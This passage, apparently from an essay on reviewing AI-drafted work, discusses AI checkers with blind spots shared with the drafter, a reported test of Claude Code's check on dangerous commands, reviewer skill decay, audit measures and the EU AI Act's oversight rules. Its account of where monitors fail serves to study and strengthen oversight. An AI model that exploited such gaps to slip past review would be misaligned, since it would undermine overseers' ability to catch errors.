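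The queue delays good submissions as well as bad ones, and people may avoid it, for example by merging code without review. *Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about institutions that accept work from anyone. A clinic already controls how many patients each doctor sees, so it can schedule time for checking, but it can't then use that time for more visits.

### Automated second checks

A second AI can check every draft without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers refused fewer than 14%. But a checker that catches most planted errors may still miss the drafter's own errors if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

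Suppose 10% of drafts have an error, and half of these errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, such as a misheard drug name in a transcript that the drafter and the checker both use. The checker catches none of the shared errors and 95% of the others, so 5.25% of drafts stay wrong. If the company tests the checker only on errors it doesn't share, it will expect 0.5%.

The checker still helps if people remain careful. If a doctor catches 80% of the remaining errors, 1.05% of signed notes will contain an error, down from 2% without the checker. But if the doctor skims notes because they are labeled "passed" and catches only 20%, 4.2% of signed notes will contain an error, about twice the rate without the checker.

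*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence because the two have correlated blind spots. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't measure how strong the correlation is. People can share an AI's blind spots too. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that the check missed than of those it blocked.

A checker is more useful when it works from different evidence than the drafter used. A checker for an AI scribe could compare the note with the recording instead of the transcript, or look up a dose in a drug database. For code, it could run the program on real data instead of relying on the agent's own tests. A model from another company may help, but it can have learned the same mistake. The best way to test a checker is to run it on real errors that independent auditors have found in the drafter's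 work.

An organisation that relies on a checker must also keep people able to work without it. Gan and Gan describe rules that require regular practice. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A clinic could ask doctors to write one note in twenty by hand. If a carefully checked AI draft saves 6 minutes, this would reduce the average saving by 0.3 minutes a note.

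Training people after the checker fails may be too late. If new training takes four months to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill each month, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until the training works. Gan and Gan also point out that accepting more false alarms is a quicker response, though someone then has to deal with the extra alarms. In their simulation, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% increased detection from 21.5% to 50.6% among staff who had stopped practising.

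### Better measures

Employers need a way to tell whether any of these remedies work. The most direct measure is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, but a precise estimate takes many seeds. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. With 25 seeds, the margin is about 19 percentage points either way. Most employers will therefore learn more about a team than about one person. They should also report false alarms, and change the seeds often enough that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

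Audits of approved work measure the error rate that remains after review, and they can find errors of kinds that nobody thought to plant. An auditor checks a random sample of signed notes against the recordings. If 10 of 500 are wrong, the remaining error rate is about 2%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Auditing the original drafts of the same notes gives *p*, and the two rates together give the catch rate. Auditors miss errors too, so an employer may want to plant errors in some of their sample.

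Time saved can remain part of the evaluation if it includes the trouble that errors cause later. If *c* is the average time a wrong document costs everyone affected, then:

net time saved = time without AI − time with AI − *c* × (error rate with AI − error rate without AI)

The error rates here are for the finished work, and the time with AI includes checking. For the ten-minute note, suppose 3% of handwritten notes are wrong and each wrong note wastes 100 minutes.

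| Drafts with an error | Kind of check | Minutes saved before counting errors | Signed notes still wrong | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Careful | 6 | 2% | 7 |
| 10% | Quick | 9 | 8% | 4 |
| 2% | Careful | 6 | 0.4% | 8.6 |
| 2% | Quick | 9 | 1.6% | 10.4 |

This measure favours the careful doctor when the drafts are worse and the quick reader when they are better. With the better drafts, the quick reader does save more time overall. But if a wrong note wastes 1,000 minutes, careful checking saves more time even with the better drafts, at 32 minutes compared with 23.

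The result depends heavily on *c*, which is hard to estimate, and an employer that wants to show large savings has a reason to choose a low figure. Some harms also don't convert sensibly into minutes, so a hospital should report serious injuries separately instead of offsetting them against time saved on paperwork.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain products and many systems in areas such as education, credit scoring and public services. A tool isn't high-risk under the Act just because a person approves its drafts.

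*Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The oversight must suit the risks and the context. Only certain biometric identification systems need separate confirmation by two people, and that rule has exceptions.

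These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

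Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the company that provides the system, while Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that both should have to address automation bias. They note that the Act mentions it only among the provider's duties, although the organisation using the system controls workload and other causes of over-reliance.

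A signature shows that a person approved a document, but not that the oversight was effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard, so warning reviewers about automation bias would not be enough if the warning didn't work. A violation would still be difficult to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, and in areas such as hiring, people may disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' working conditions and when they made each decision; a record of 200 approvals in ten minutes, for example, would be hard to defend.

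Catch rates and audits would be stronger evidence, but Article 14 doesn't require either. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how organisations should test reviewers or keep them competent once AI does the routine work. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps.

European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a decision can therefore count as automated even if a person had the power to decide otherwise and the organisation met its oversight duties under the AI Act.
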